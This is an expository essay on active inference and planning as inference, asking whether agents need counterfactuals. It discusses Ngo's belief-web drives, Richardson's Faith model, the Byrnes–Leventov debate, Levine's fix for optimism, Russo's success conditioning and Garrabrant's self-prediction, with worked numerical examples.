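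The rule is meant for news, so it isn't at fault here. If a well-informed friend told the runner that their chance had risen to 28%, the runner could reasonably suspect a weak field, which would improve their prospects whether or not they trained. A goal carries no such information. In Ngo's example, it helps only if it leaves unchanged the runner's estimates of how likely success would be with training and without it. Since the runner will either train or not, one of those estimates is always about something they won't do.

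### Drives and anchors

Ngo's remedy is to replace the goal's fixed number with a weak upward force, which he calls a drive, on the belief that the runner will win. Evidence holds other beliefs in place as "anchors". It holds the conditionals firmly but hardly constrains the belief about training, because any value of that belief makes itself true. The upward pull on P(win) therefore mostly moves P(train), possibly all the way to 1. Ngo defines a fully rational agent as the limit in which the drives become arbitrarily weak compared with the anchors.

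Ngo credits the idea to the AI researcher Davidad, who called it "nilpotent preferences". In mathematics, a nilpotent quantity can be nonzero but becomes zero when multiplied by itself enough times, and such quantities can represent infinitely small nudges. As Ngo recalls, Davidad first described an agent whose preference distribution moves ever closer to its beliefs, and later suggested that the agent might need only the nudges and no preference distribution. Ngo's view has changed in a similar way. His earlier post *On Goal-Models* gave the agent a separate model of how it wants the world to be, but he now suspects that evolution gives humans a few basic drives, which act on beliefs such as "I will feel pleasure tomorrow". On this view, a belief about finishing a dissertation counts as a goal because those drives can shift it.

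The direction in which the drive moves $x$ depends on the slope of P(win):

$$\frac{dP(\text{win})}{dx} = P(\text{win} \mid \text{train}) - P(\text{win} \mid \text{no training}) = 0.32$$

This slope has the same function as the thermostat's gain. The runner follows it without listing any options, but the slope is the difference between the prospects of two options, so the web has to contain both.

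Ngo gives no equations for drives and anchors, but we can model them with springs. Suppose each conditional is on a spring that pulls it back to the value the evidence supports, and let $r$ be the strength of the drive relative to the springs. The drive pulls harder on the conditional for the more probable option, because raising that one does more for P(win). The conditionals then settle at

$$P(\text{win} \mid \text{train}) = 0.36 + rx \qquad P(\text{win} \mid \text{no training}) = 0.04 + r(1-x)$$

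and $x$ drifts towards whichever option now appears better. The runner starts with $x$ at 0.25.

| Drive, $r$ | P(win given training) at first | P(win given no training) at first | Final P(train) | Final belief in winning | Real chance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 0.56 | 0.64 | 0 | 0.84 | 0.04 |
| 0.4 | 0.46 | 0.34 | 1 | 0.76 | 0.36 |
| 0.1 | 0.39 | 0.12 | 1 | 0.46 | 0.36 |
| 0.01 | 0.36 | 0.05 | 1 | 0.37 | 0.36 |

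When the drive is strongest, the runner becomes convinced that they will win without training and stays at home, whereas when it is weakest, they are certain to train and are almost exactly right about their chances. In this model the remedy resolves both objections, because it requires no target and the distortion disappears as the drive weakens.

It works because the springs hold only the conditionals in place, not $x$. Suppose the runner's record of training one month in four also holds $x$ in place, with a spring a tenth as strong as the others. A drive of 0.01 then raises $x$ from 0.25 to only 0.28, and a weaker drive raises it less. The limit that keeps the conditionals accurate therefore also leaves the runner's habits almost unchanged, unless evidence about the runner's own conduct is not allowed to anchor $x$.

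Ngo can defend the exemption, since a belief that makes itself true can't be mistaken. But his explanation of procrastination depends on habits and identity holding such beliefs in place. An ideal agent might lack these constraints, but people have many, so a vanishingly weak drive would leave them as they are.

Evidence also doesn't determine which conditional probabilities the web should anchor. The numbers that give a 0.36 chance of winning after training also imply that the runner trained before 75% of wins and 18% of losses. If the web anchored those two figures instead, raising P(win) would produce the column for Jeffrey's rule. If it anchored all four, only the original distribution would satisfy them, and a vanishing drive would change nothing. The web should anchor the pair that stays the same when the runner changes how much they train, and finding that pair requires some knowledge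 of what training causes.

An agent could sometimes learn this from its own conduct. If the runner began training three months in four, they would still win 36% of the races they trained for, but the share of wins that followed training would rise from 75% to 96%. The runner would see which figures had changed. This works only if the amount of training varies for reasons that don't also affect the race, as an injury would. So Ngo's remedy keeps the conditionals accurate once the web holds them fixed as facts about the world, but it assumes that the right ones have already been chosen.

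### Richardson's version

In a footnote, Ngo mentions that Richardson has a similar approach to decisions and suspects, but is not confident, that it has the same problems. Samiei and colleagues describe Richardson's approach. Their agent has a belief $p(s)$ about the state of the world, a utility for each outcome, and a model of which outcomes follow from each action in each state. They add an optimistic part of the mind, called "Faith", that the agent cannot control. Faith disbelieves bad outcomes, more strongly the worse they are. The agent takes the action that leaves the least conflict between Faith and its other beliefs.

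If $\beta_p$ is the agent's confidence in its belief about the world, $\beta_b$ its attention to Faith, and $EU(s,a)$ the expected utility of action $a$ in state $s$, the conflict is, apart from a constant,

$$-\beta_p \log \sum_s p(s)\, e^{(\beta_b/\beta_p)\,EU(s,a)}$$

The paper proves that the agent maximises expected utility when confidence in $p(s)$ is overwhelming, and that when attention to Faith is overwhelming, it picks the action with the best possible result in any state, however improbable that state is.

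Suppose our runner must choose between a local race, with a utility of 5 whatever happens, and an elite race, with a utility of 10 if they are in top form and 0 otherwise. They think there is a 20% chance that they are in top form, so the elite race has an expected utility of only 2. If Faith has little weight, the runner enters the local race. They switch to the elite race once their attention to Faith exceeds about 28% of their confidence in their belief about their form. At the switching point, the compromise that minimises the conflict for the elite race gives an 80% chance of top form, four times the 20% that the evidence supports.

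Ngo's suspicion appears mostly wrong. Faith has no target probability, so nobody can set it at an arbitrary or impossible level, and when faith is weak enough, the agent takes the best action. The result for overwhelming confidence nearly proves what Ngo hopes vanishing drives will achieve.

But the proof also assumes that the agent has complete confidence in its model of what each action leads to. Ngo needs to protect these conditionals, and the proof does so only by assumption. If the agent's confidence in that model were limited, Faith would distort it too, and the agent would overrate what its actions achieve. The agent also calculates the conflict for every action and chooses the action with the least, so it still does the search that Ngo objected to in FixDT.

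Samiei and colleagues acknowledge the need to restrict what can change. An agent whose beliefs, preferences and actions conflict can change its action, learn to want what it has, or change its beliefs about the world, which is wishful thinking. They reject wishful thinking because it may lead to more inconsistency later. But their algorithm processes one part of the web at a time, and the later inconsistency may lie outside that part. A separate procedure determines what the agent may change, so its designer has to rule out wishful thinking.

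### Getting stuck, and reading actions as evidence

A FixDT agent can jump to the best fixed point from anywhere, but Ngo concedes that a belief web has no mechanism for this and may settle in a poor equilibrium. *On decision-prediction fixed points* gives the example of people's beliefs about their own competence. People who think they are competent work at improving and become more competent, while those who think they are incompetent get worse because they don't try, so both groups' beliefs are accurate.

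Weakening the drive doesn't free an agent from such a trap. Suppose the runner has to both train and rest. Doing both gives a 0.36 chance of winning, doing neither gives 0.04, and doing only one gives 0.02, because training without rest causes injuries and rest without training loses fitness. If the runner's probability of resting is $y$, the slope of P(win) with respect to training is $0.36y - 0.02$. When $y$ is 0.05 the slope is negative, so a drive towards winning makes the runner *less* likely to train. The same calculation applies to resting, so a runner who starts with both probabilities at 0.05 ends up doing neither. A runner who starts with both at 0.10 ends up doing both, and in each case the strength of the drive affects only how fast the runner gets there.

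Ngo's tentative solution is for the web to explore hypotheticals without interference from its existing beliefs, and then move probability gradually towards a better equilibrium. The runner would work out what would happen if they both trained and rested, even though they firmly expect to do neither. This is close to the most demanding sense of counterfactual reasoning, and Ngo doesn't yet have a method for it. A commenter on the post suggested that a web with many more beliefs than its decisions need would always have some room to move towards a better equilibrium. The reply was that a larger web also has more ways to get trapped.

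Ngo also concedes that belief webs appear to follow evidential decision theory, in which an agent judges an action by what it would be evidence for. In a web that learned from the heater records, a drive towards warmth would make the agent less likely to turn the heater on. He hopes that webs might still have some of the properties of rival theories in which agents reason from logically impossible suppositions.

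Deliberation itself may also remove the misleading correlations. One defence of evidential decision theory holds that sophisticated agents can introspect on their beliefs and desires, and that once they know these, their action gives them no further evidence about its causes. Critics have used mathematical models of deliberation to argue that this defence fails. Huttegger, in *Reconciling Evidential and Causal Decision Theory*, argues that on an adequate understanding of rational deliberation it succeeds for some deliberative processes, though he calls his proposal modest. A belief web also reaches its decisions through gradual changes in belief, so a similar process might work there. That process would not help an agent that had only the heater records, unless the agent could also detect whatever made people turn their heaters on.

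## The view that active inference only moves the problem

Every account so far relies on something that stands in for knowledge of what actions cause, such as the thermostat's gain or the FixDT agent's map from beliefs to outcomes. Sceptics conclude that active inference has only moved the problem of counterfactuals. Some also doubt that the theory adds anything to more ordinary descriptions of the same systems.

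### A thermostat under two descriptions

Steven Byrnes (2023), in *Why I'm not into the Free Energy Principle*, agrees that the cortex predicts its inputs and learns from its errors, but objects to using the word "prediction" for everything an organism does. An engineer would describe a thermostat as a feedback controller, not as a device that fulfils its own predictions. A metal coil moves with the temperature and switches on a heater when it passes a set point. Byrnes proposes comparing the two descriptions with a quiz that asks what happens if the coil is sticky, if the heater can turn on only once an hour, or if two thermostats control one heater through an AND gate or an OR gate. He bets that people who think in terms of feedback would find the questions easy and people who think in terms of prediction would struggle.

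To illustrate his point with the gates, suppose one thermostat is set to 18 degrees and the other to 20. With an AND gate, the heater runs only while both call for heat, so it keeps the room near 18. With an OR gate, it keeps the room near 20. Someone who treated the pair as one agent with two equally precise predictions would average them and expect 19, which is wrong in both cases. They could add the gate to their model, but only after working out what it does, which already answers the question.

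If Byrnes is right, active inference also doesn't explain why the thermostat can do without counterfactuals. A feedback loop works without comparing alternatives, whether or not anyone describes it as predicting.

Roman Leventov (2023), in *A reply to Byrnes on the Free Energy Principle*, answers that control theory's tools suit engineered systems but are very incomplete for brains and neural networks, which grow or learn. He also points out that nobody knows what design the first human-level AI will have, so a framework that covers any design is useful. He says that goals in active inference are beliefs about the future, whereas reinforcement learning researchers still lack a general account of what a goal is.

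Byrnes responds with an imaginary lizard that moves to warm spots when cold and to cool spots when hot. If we looked inside its brain and found neurons carrying out, line by line, a standard reinforcement learning algorithm called PPO, we could correctly say that the lizard runs PPO. We would learn much less about how it works from being told that it "predicts" a constant body temperature. Leventov concedes that the PPO description is more precise, but he still finds the more abstract one useful for thinking about agency.

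That concession matters for counterfactuals because the lizard learns by comparing results. PPO makes an action more likely if its result was better than the agent usually gets in that situation. The description in terms of prediction leaves this comparison out, so someone who knew only that description might wrongly conclude that the lizard never compares anything.

### What the free energy principle leaves out

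Leventov distinguishes the free energy principle from active inference, since the literature often conflates them. Under the principle, anything that keeps itself intact can be described as minimising free energy. Byrnes calls this an unfalsifiable tautology, and says that Friston accepts as much. According to Leventov, the principle covers only a system's beliefs about the present and doesn't include action selection. Active inference adds the assumptions that the agent has beliefs about the future and that it selects actions to minimise expected free energy relative to those beliefs. Leventov admits that much of the literature "papers over" the step from the principle to active inference. He prefers to say that the principle inspired active inference, because he isn't convinced that anyone has derived active inference from it.

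The free energy principle doesn't describe how anything chooses, whereas in active inference, as Leventov defines it, the agent chooses by comparing its options. So even if everything that persists minimises free energy, and doing so requires no counterfactuals, it doesn't follow that choice requires none. Anyone who claims that an agent acts without comparing options needs to identify a specific mechanism, such as the reflex loop, and show that the agent uses it.

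Byrnes asked Leventov for an example of something the principle covers that isn't an active inference agent. Byrnes would have guessed a room with a thermostat and a heater, but Leventov had already classed that as an active inference agent. Nothing in a thermostat scores future actions, so the definition can fit it only as a description of its behavior.

### Rewriting one agent as another

Supporters often present the generality of active inference as a strength. In *Active Inference as a Model of Agency*, Da Costa, Tenka and colleagues (2024) claim that any reinforcement learning algorithm that meets their assumptions could in theory be rewritten as an active inference algorithm. Ngo says in a March 2025 essay that active inference contains expected utility maximisation as a special case, once the value of information is set aside.

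Ngo's claim follows from the second form of expected free energy. Without the information gain, a plan's score is minus its expected log preference, which equals minus its expected utility, up to an additive constant. (Dropping the information gain also removes the matching effect that made an uncertain meal rank above a certain one.) The active inference agent then makes the same calculation as the utility maximiser, from the same predicted outcomes for each plan. If the utility maximiser has to know what would follow from the plans it rejects, so does the active inference agent.

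Active inference may cover a narrower class of agents than its supporters suggest. Kuhn (2025), in *Addressing the Subsumption Thesis*, imagines a paraglider choosing between two mountains. She has a 60% chance of reaching the top of the first, which is 1 km high, and a 40% chance of reaching the top of the second, which is 1.5 km high. If she fails, she ends up in a chasm, with a reward of zero.

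| | Lower mountain | Higher mountain |
|---|---|---|
| Expected height (km) | 0.60 | 0.60 |
| Expected free energy, apart from a constant | −1.27 | −1.27 |
| Expected square root of height | 0.60 | 0.49 |

If the preference distribution is a softmax of the heights, an active inference agent is indifferent between the mountains. A cautious paraglider, whose utility is the square root of the height, prefers the lower one. Active inference can reproduce her choice if her utilities replace the heights in the softmax, but Kuhn thinks that letting each agent have its own utilities fits badly with the physical, non-subjective philosophy behind the theory. Kuhn also finds that when the agent can observe the state of the world, active inference has the same objective as a utility maximiser with a limited capacity to deliberate, and that when it can't, the two objectives differ by one term.

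The translation also works in the other direction. Da Costa and colleagues describe a maze in which one arm pays $1,000 for each time step the agent spends there, another costs $1,000, and a cue reveals which is which. An active inference agent checks the cue first, while an agent that maximises expected reward has no preference about where to go first. But if the designer takes $1 off the reward for staying in the middle and raises the loss to $1,001, the reward maximiser behaves exactly like the active inference agent. Da Costa and colleagues note this, but object that such adjustments are impractical in complex environments.

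These results concern behaviour, and two agents can behave identically without computing the same things. One chess program might search through the possible moves in an endgame, while another looks up the best move in a table. They play the same moves, but only the first compares moves during the game. So the generality of these results doesn't, on its own, rule out removing a comparison by rewriting the agent.

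However, the rewriting that Da Costa and colleagues describe tends to add comparisons. A trained reinforcement learning agent may simply respond to its situation, whereas their algorithm evaluates "each possible sequence of future actions". If the agent has four possible actions and the rewritten version plans five steps ahead, it has to score 1,024 sequences to arrive at the same response.

Causal knowledge is harder to remove than comparison. The chess table contains the right moves only because whoever built it took account of the rules, and it would have to change if the rules did. In an environment that never changes, a fixed response may be enough. But if two agents continue to behave alike when the effects of their actions change, each must contain something that changes with those effects, or someone must keep adjusting it from outside. The sceptics are right that rewriting an agent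 can move this knowledge between the agent, its body and its designer.

### A description that fits a stone

A system such as a rock can behave *as if* it made an inference without computing one. A commenter on Byrnes's post accepts that, under the free energy principle, even rocks "learn" about their surroundings, because a rock's temperature counts as an inference about the temperature outside.

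Da Costa and colleagues say that they don't consider what an agent represents. They start from the actual probabilities of everything the agent and its environment do, and assume that the agent responds deterministically to its environment. If $a$ stands for the agent's future actions and $h$ for its history, they show that

$$-\log P(a \mid h) = E_{P(s,o \mid a,h)}\big[\log P(s \mid a,h) - \log P(s,o \mid h)\big]$$

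The right-hand side has the form of an expected free energy, so actions with lower scores are more probable. But $P(s,o \mid h)$, which the paper interprets as the agent's preferences, is the probability of what will actually happen.

Even a stone on a ridge fits this description. Suppose there is a 90% chance of an east wind, which will roll the stone into the western valley, and a 10% chance of a west wind, which will roll it into the eastern one. If the stone rolls west, the wind must have come from the east, so the expected free energy of rolling west is −ln 0.9, or 0.105. For rolling east, it is −ln 0.1, or 2.30. Converting these values back into probabilities gives the original 90% and 10%. In this notation, the stone "prefers" an east wind and "selects" the roll with the lower expected free energy.

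Da Costa and colleagues intend their theory for biological agents, and they define an agent's actions as things it has agency over, which excludes the stone. But the derivation uses only the probabilities and the assumption of determinism, so it would give the same scores for a person who turns on the heater nine times in ten after careful thought and for one who does so from habit. We could use the equation to describe the stone as comparing two plans or as fulfilling a prediction without comparing anything, but neither description would tell us how stones work.

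The claim that an agent needs no counterfactuals is therefore empty if its only support is that a description of this kind fits. Supporting it requires looking at what happens inside the agent. Byrnes's distinction between explicit and implicit prediction helps here. A weather computer predicts explicitly, because it produces a signal now that is designed to match a later one. A mechanical thermostat predicts only implicitly, since nobody adjusts its set point to match the weather. Leventov complains that Byrnes doesn't define these terms, but Byrnes's account of the weather computer comes close to a definition.

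By this standard, the mountain-car agent makes explicit predictions, because it learned what forces to expect. It also computes its actions without comparing plans, since its equations contain no such comparison. Whether the same is true of a human brain when a person reaches for a cup is an empirical question, and the generality of the free energy principle can't settle it.

### When moving the problem helps

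A defender of active inference can argue that moving the problem may still be progress. Mathematicians often solve an equation by converting it into one they know how to solve. This argument holds if an agent can learn or observe the new quantity but couldn't observe the old one.

Byrnes explains that the old quantity is hard to learn because a bad outcome doesn't show which other action would have been better, whereas a failed prediction comes with an observation of what the agent should have predicted. He concludes that perception and action need at least partly different algorithms, even though one equation can cover both. Leventov replies that we should also study the combined system, because perception exists to guide action. That may be so, but studying them together doesn't give the agent the missing information about other actions.

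A controller can often use a single reflex gain instead of a long list of outcomes for actions it never took. If a heat pump raises its output by 0.1 units and the reading rises by 0.08 degrees, the gain is 0.8 degrees per unit. The controller can measure this gain from an action it actually took, then use it to convert any temperature error into a correction to the output. This works only while the gain stays roughly constant.

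The FixDT map is a less clear case, because the agent sees how the world responds only when it adopts a belief, and only to that belief. This is why the robot with the false hypothesis about its motor stayed trapped.

Another commenter on Byrnes's post offers a different candidate. To model someone with reinforcement learning, a researcher needs that person's reward function, which nobody can observe directly. In the commenter's version of active inference, the researcher needs only $p(o,a)$, the long-run joint distribution of the person's observations and actions, and can estimate it by watching the person. The commenter suggests training an AI system to reproduce the human distribution, then training a second system to achieve somewhat better outcomes while keeping the same distribution of actions. Matching the human distribution of actions might keep the second system from taking drastic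 measures.

Byrnes doubts that anyone could collect the necessary data. Most human actions, such as deciding what to think about, are invisible. It can also be hard to tell a deliberate movement from a random jostle. And an AI system that invented something new would produce outcomes that appear in no record of human behaviour.

Even perfect heater records wouldn't be enough to work out what a heater does to a room, because they are only a sample from $p(o,a)$. That distribution is easier to observe than a reward function, and it may well help a researcher predict behaviour in familiar conditions. But an agent choosing what to do needs to know what its actions cause, and $p(o,a)$ doesn't include that.

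### Too simple and too flexible

Demski is sympathetic to the search for a single theory of belief and action, but in a forum discussion he complains that active inference unifies them too simply and has too many degrees of freedom. He thinks a theory earns some credit for simplicity but should lose it if the simple version is wrong and needs additions. He gives curiosity as an example. An agent that just avoids surprise should prefer the familiar, but he thinks people are closer to seeking novelty. Expected free energy addresses this objection by rewarding information gain, but it gives the modeller another part to choose, in addition to the preference distribution and the precision. In Kuhn's example, the modeller can pick preferences that make the paraglider climb either mountain, so her choice alone can't count against the theory.

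Utility theory has much the same freedom, since some utility function will fit almost any single choice. Leventov similarly says that the assumptions of active inference are no more arbitrary than those of its rivals in reinforcement learning. This is a fair defence of active inference as a modelling tool, but it doesn't support using the theory's success in fitting behaviour as evidence that agents manage without counterfactuals.

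Specific versions of the theory are easier to test. Demski suggests an experiment in which an animal pushes an object towards a target while false feedback makes it believe that the object is further from the target than it is. The experimenter then suddenly corrects the feedback. If the animal acts to make its earlier belief true, it should first push the object back to where it had thought the object was. If it only wants the object to reach the target, it should continue from the object's real position. Demski warns that an animal might also go back because it knows the route from there better, and that only some versions of active inference predict the detour, because others may behave exactly like utility maximisation.

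## Whether inferring actions from a wanted outcome picks good actions

Suppose a colleague takes either the bus or the train to work, and today she arrived on time. If the bus is usually late, you would infer that she took the train. Planning as inference applies the same reasoning to an agent's own future. The agent assumes that the wanted outcome has occurred, infers which action preceded it, and takes that action. If this reliably picked good actions, an agent would never have to rank its options.

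The inference uses Bayes' rule. If $S$ stands for success,

$$P(a \mid S) = \frac{P(S \mid a)\,P(a)}{P(S)}$$

$P(a)$ is the probability the agent gives to action $a$ before it assumes anything about the outcome. The agent can apply the rule without computing these terms. It can imagine many actions drawn at random from $P(a)$, imagine how each one turns out, discard the failures and copy one of the remaining actions. It still imagines actions it won't take, but it never scores them against each other. An action the agent is sure not to take gets a probability of zero, however good it is, but it doesn't cause a division by zero because the rule divides by the probability of success.

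Nuijten and colleagues trace this approach to work by Attias in 2003, which Toussaint and Storkey extended in 2006. Kiefer (2025), in *Intrinsic motivation as constrained entropy maximization*, classes active inference as a form of it, in which the agent reasons backward from preferred outcomes to the plans most likely to produce them. Engineers use a version of it to train language models. They collect many attempts at a task, keep the successful ones and train the model to imitate them. Russo (2026), in *Success Conditioning as Policy Improvement*, gives the first general account of what this procedure optimises.

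### The pull of habit

Demski gives an example in which planning as inference goes badly wrong. Someone has $25 and needs $200 for rent. They could gamble the $25, with a 1 in 16 chance of ending up with the $200. They also know tomorrow's winning lottery numbers, and entering those would certainly get them the money. But they have to choose the digits one at a time, and someone who chose digits at random would enter the winning numbers only one time in a million.

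Demski doesn't say how likely the person is to gamble, so I'll assume a probability of 0.5, with nearly all the remaining probability on actions that don't raise the money. The probability of gambling and getting the rent is then 0.5 × 1/16, or about 0.03, while the probability of entering the right lottery numbers and getting the rent is 0.000001. Given that the person gets the rent, they are therefore about 31,000 times more likely to have gambled than to have entered the right numbers, even though gambling fails 15 times out of 16.

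The agent can condition on success again, starting from its new probabilities. Each round divides the odds of gambling by 16.

| Times conditioned | Odds of gambling against the lottery | Real chance of getting the rent |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 500,000 to 1 | 3.1% |
| 1 | 31,250 to 1 | 6.3% |
| 2 | 1,953 to 1 | 6.3% |
| 3 | 122 to 1 | 7.0% |
| 4 | 7.6 to 1 | 17% |
| 5 | 0.48 to 1 | 70% |
| 6 | 0.03 to 1 | 97% |

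The lottery overtakes gambling only in the fifth round. If we treat the number of rounds as a measure of how long the agent thinks, the bias towards familiar actions shows which actions the agent considers first when it has little time. Demski finds this a fairly nice account of limited rationality, but objects that neither people nor AI systems generally search in this random way.

A commenter objected that someone who knows the winning numbers should expect to enter them. Demski replied that such a person knows what would happen if they entered those numbers, but that this doesn't make them likely to do so by chance. He agreed that the result reverses if "enter the winning numbers" counts as a single action. If that action had a starting probability of 0.1, one round would favour the lottery by about 3 to 1. The result therefore depends on how the agent divides its behaviour into actions,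 which Bayes' rule doesn't determine.

Russo proves that conditioning on success once never lowers the success rate. The proportional gain equals the variance of the success rates across the actions the agent might take, divided by the square of their average. In the rent example this is almost exactly 1, which is why the first round doubled the chance of getting the rent. The gain can also be tiny. In Russo's example, one option succeeds 49.5% of the time and another 50.5%, and the agent initially chooses between them at random. One round raises its success rate from 50% to 50.005%, which is 1% of the possible improvement. The agent would need about 230 rounds to choose the better option 99% of the time, although anyone with enough data could identify that option immediately.

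Russo sees this failure as cautious and easy to notice, because the agent's behaviour hardly changes. That reassures an engineer who starts with a reasonably good system, but it doesn't help the person who has to pay the rent.

### Optimism about the world

A different failure arises when outcomes depend partly on luck. Levine (2018) explains how it happens and how to prevent it in *Reinforcement Learning and Control as Probabilistic Inference*. To condition on success when outcomes come in degrees, he sets the probability of success to the exponential of the reward, which is $e^{-c}$ for a cost $c$. Suppose a safe action has a cost of 1, and a risky one has a cost of either 0 or 10 with equal chance. The risky action is worse because its average cost is 5.

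If the agent starts out equally likely to take either action, it compares

$$\text{safe: } e^{-1} \approx 0.37 \qquad\qquad \text{risky: } \tfrac12\left(e^{0} + e^{-10}\right) \approx 0.50$$

and picks the risky action 58% of the time. The free outcome contributes almost all of the 0.50, while the outcome that costs 10 contributes almost nothing. Conditioning also changes the agent's forecast. If it takes the risky action and succeeds, the outcome was almost certainly the free one, so the probability of that outcome rises from 50% to 99.995%. As Levine puts it, the agent assumes that it can influence the dynamics, meaning the probabilities with which the world responds to its actions.

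Repeated conditioning eventually overcame the habit in the rent example, but here it makes the failure worse. After ten rounds, the agent picks the risky action 96% of the time.

Levine's remedy is to let inference change the agent's actions but not the dynamics. Ordinary conditioning is equivalent to finding the joint distribution $q(a,o)$ over actions and outcomes that minimises a variational free energy, with $p(a)\,p(o \mid a)\,e^{-c(o)}$ in the place of the generative model. When nothing restricts $q$, the minimum changes both the action probabilities and the outcome probabilities. Levine requires $q(o \mid a)$ to equal $p(o \mid a)$, so that only the action probabilities can move. The two procedures then give

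$$\text{unrestricted: } q(a) \propto p(a)\sum_o p(o \mid a)\,e^{-c(o)} \qquad\quad \text{dynamics fixed: } q(a) \propto p(a)\,e^{-\sum_o p(o \mid a)\,c(o)}$$

The first averages over chance outcomes after taking the exponential, and the second averages before. With the dynamics fixed, the risky action has a weight of $e^{-5}$, or 0.007, and the safe one has 0.37, so the agent picks the risky action only 2% of the time. Doubling every cost now helps, reducing the 2% to 0.03%. In problems with several steps, the same restriction makes the agent value its next state by the average of what might follow, whereas under unrestricted conditioning the best possibility dominates.

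Levine shows that the remedy is a case of structured variational inference, which looks for the best approximation to a distribution within a limited family. People usually limit the family because the exact answer is too hard to compute, but in this example it is easy to compute and leads to the wrong action. The family is limited here because the agent controls its action but not its luck. Bayes' rule doesn't use that fact, so someone has to add it.

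To apply the restriction, the agent or its designer must know which parts of the model the agent can change, and must make the counterfactual assumption that $p(o \mid a)$ would stay the same if the agent acted differently. In Ngo's runner example, the estimates of winning with and without training also had to be held fixed. The restriction can't correct a $p(o \mid a)$ that was already misleading, such as one learned from the heater records. The restricted formula also contains the expected cost of every action, so an agent that uses it is again ranking its options.

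The original inference may not have been mistaken. The first round raised the success rate from 0.434 to 0.444, as Russo's theorem implies it must, but it also raised the average cost from 3 to 3.3. Conditioning therefore increased success as Levine defines it, but that definition doesn't reflect the goal of keeping average costs down. Suppose instead that the probability of success is $1 - c/10$, where $c$ is the cost. The safe action then succeeds with probability 0.9 and the risky one with probability 0.5. With no restriction on the dynamics, the risky action is picked 36% of the time after one round of conditioning and only 0.3% of the time after ten.

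This works only if the agent copies the inferred action and ignores the inferred luck. If it believed the revised forecast, it would still think the risky action was almost sure to turn out well. Russo draws a similar distinction for problems with several steps. Successful attempts contain both good actions and lucky responses from the environment, and an agent that imitates them reproduces the actions but "cannot re-create the luck".

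The difficulty disappears when the world responds predictably. Russo points out that in text generation, each new word is added to the text so far, so success never depends on a lucky response from the environment. *What type of inference is planning?* (2024) shows more generally that when an action always has the same result in the same state, inferring the most probable successful sequence of actions is equivalent to planning. When results vary, a sequence chosen in advance falls short, as it did for the agent with the two cupboards.

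*MDP Planning as Policy Inference* (2026) avoids the optimism in another way. Its method infers a rule that specifies what to do in every situation, and makes rules with higher expected returns more probable. The expected return averages over good and bad luck before the inference starts. This approach is sensible, but it again scores each option.

### Desired outcomes in active inference

An active inference agent has a preference distribution over observations rather than a single event called "success" to condition on. *The Two Kinds of Free Energy and the Bayesian Revolution* (Gottwald and Braun, 2020) compares several ways of getting from such a distribution to an action. In the simplest, which uses Jeffrey's rule, the agent draws a goal at random from its preference distribution, assumes the goal has happened, and infers what it must have done.

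Suppose a traveller can either go north to look for the northern lights or visit a museum. A traveller who goes north sees the lights 5% of the time and clouds otherwise. The traveller's preference distribution gives 0.70 to the lights, 0.29 to the museum and 0.01 to clouds. They start out equally likely to choose either trip.

| Method | Probability of going north |
|---|---|
| Jeffrey's rule | 71% |
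| Conditioning on success | 13% |
| Conditioning on success, dynamics fixed | 4% |
| Expected free energy, precision of 1 | 5% |

Under Jeffrey's rule, if the goal is to see the lights, the traveller goes north even if the chance of seeing them is one in a million, because the traveller couldn't see them on any other trip. Gottwald and Braun object that this method chooses a goal by how desirable it is, without considering whether the agent can achieve it.

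Conditioning on success takes both into account. For the second row of the table, the probability of success is the preference for whatever the traveller sees, so the trip north has a weight of 0.05 × 0.70 + 0.95 × 0.01, or about 0.04, against 0.29 for the museum. Gottwald and Braun show that this is equivalent to a version of active inference they call direct active inference, which multiplies the preferences directly into the generative model. It has the optimism described above, so it sends the traveller north three times as often as the version with the dynamics fixed.

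The more common version of active inference, which uses expected free energy, predicts what each plan would lead to before scoring it. Wanting to see the lights therefore doesn't make clear skies seem more likely, but "reasoning backward" describes the method only loosely. Gottwald and Braun say that building such scores into the model "presupposes optimal behavior". If the agent picks a good plan, it does so because of the comparison that produced the scores.

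The methods also differ in whether the agent should match its preferred distribution or just make preferred outcomes likely. In the earlier example, plan A feeds the agent 80% of the time, plan C always feeds it, and the preferred probability of being fed is 0.9. Conditioning on success gives A a weight of 0.74 and C a weight of 0.90, so C ranks first. Expected free energy ranked A first because it rewards matching the preferred distribution.

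Habit can affect this version too. Kiefer mentions that full active inference models include a "habit" prior over plans, which expected free energy modifies. Suppose the person with the rent to pay has such a prior, with the same odds of 500,000 to 1 in favour of gambling, and a preference of 0.999 for having the money. With a precision of 1, gambling is still nearly 1,000 times more probable than the lottery. The lottery becomes the more probable choice once the precision exceeds about 2.1. So precision works much like the number of rounds of conditioning, and someone has to set it high enough to overcome the habit.

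Gottwald and Braun also question whether the common version counts as inference. In variational inference, the agent adjusts its beliefs to fit a fixed model. But expected free energy depends on the agent's beliefs about future states, so a model that contains it changes with those beliefs. Researchers usually ignore this dependence. Perception and action then minimise two different free energies, which Gottwald and Braun regard as a design choice that doesn't follow from the mathematics. Nuijten and colleagues later proposed epistemic priors that avoid this split but still depend on the agent's beliefs.

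Gottwald and Braun also raise a more practical problem with the models they examined, which treated successive hidden states as independent. Agents built this way failed at simple navigation on a grid. This weakness comes from an approximation that some researchers had already begun to replace at the time.

### Copying what a winner would have done

Scott Garrabrant found a way to remove the bias towards habit while still inferring actions from success. In his talk *What Would I Do? Self-prediction in Simple Algorithms* (2020), he describes a game in which going left always wins and going right wins half the time. The player is a program that uses a logical inductor to estimate how likely it is to have taken each action, given that it won. It then chooses its action with those probabilities.

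The inductor also predicts what the program will do, and its predictions become accurate over time. So the probability of each action must end up equal to its probability given success:

$$P(a) = P(a \mid S) = \frac{P(a)\,P(S \mid a)}{P(S)}$$

An action with probability zero satisfies this equation. For any other action, we can divide both sides by $P(a)$, which leaves $P(S \mid a) = P(S)$. So all the actions that the program sometimes takes must win equally often.

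A program that takes only one action always meets this condition, whether that action is good or bad. For example, a program that always goes right wins half its games. It goes right in every game it wins, so copying its winning behaviour means going right again. Someone who always gambles for the rent also meets the condition. This is consistent with Russo's result, since success rates can't vary between actions when there is only one.

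Small random trials of the other actions separate the good cases from the bad. If the program mostly takes action $a$ and occasionally tries $b$, conditioning on success changes the odds between them to

$$\frac{P(b \mid S)}{P(a \mid S)} = \frac{P(b)}{P(a)} \times \frac{P(S \mid b)}{P(S \mid a)}$$

Each time the program copies its winning behaviour, the share of $b$ grows if $b$ wins more often than $a$ and shrinks if it wins less often. Certainty about $a$ can therefore survive trials of every alternative only if none of them wins more often than $a$. Suppose the program goes right 99% of the time and left 1%. The odds in favour of left double each round, and left becomes the more probable action in the seventh. If the program instead starts with 99% on left, the odds in favour of right halve each round. "Always left" and "always right" are both fixed points, but beliefs near either one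 move towards "always left".

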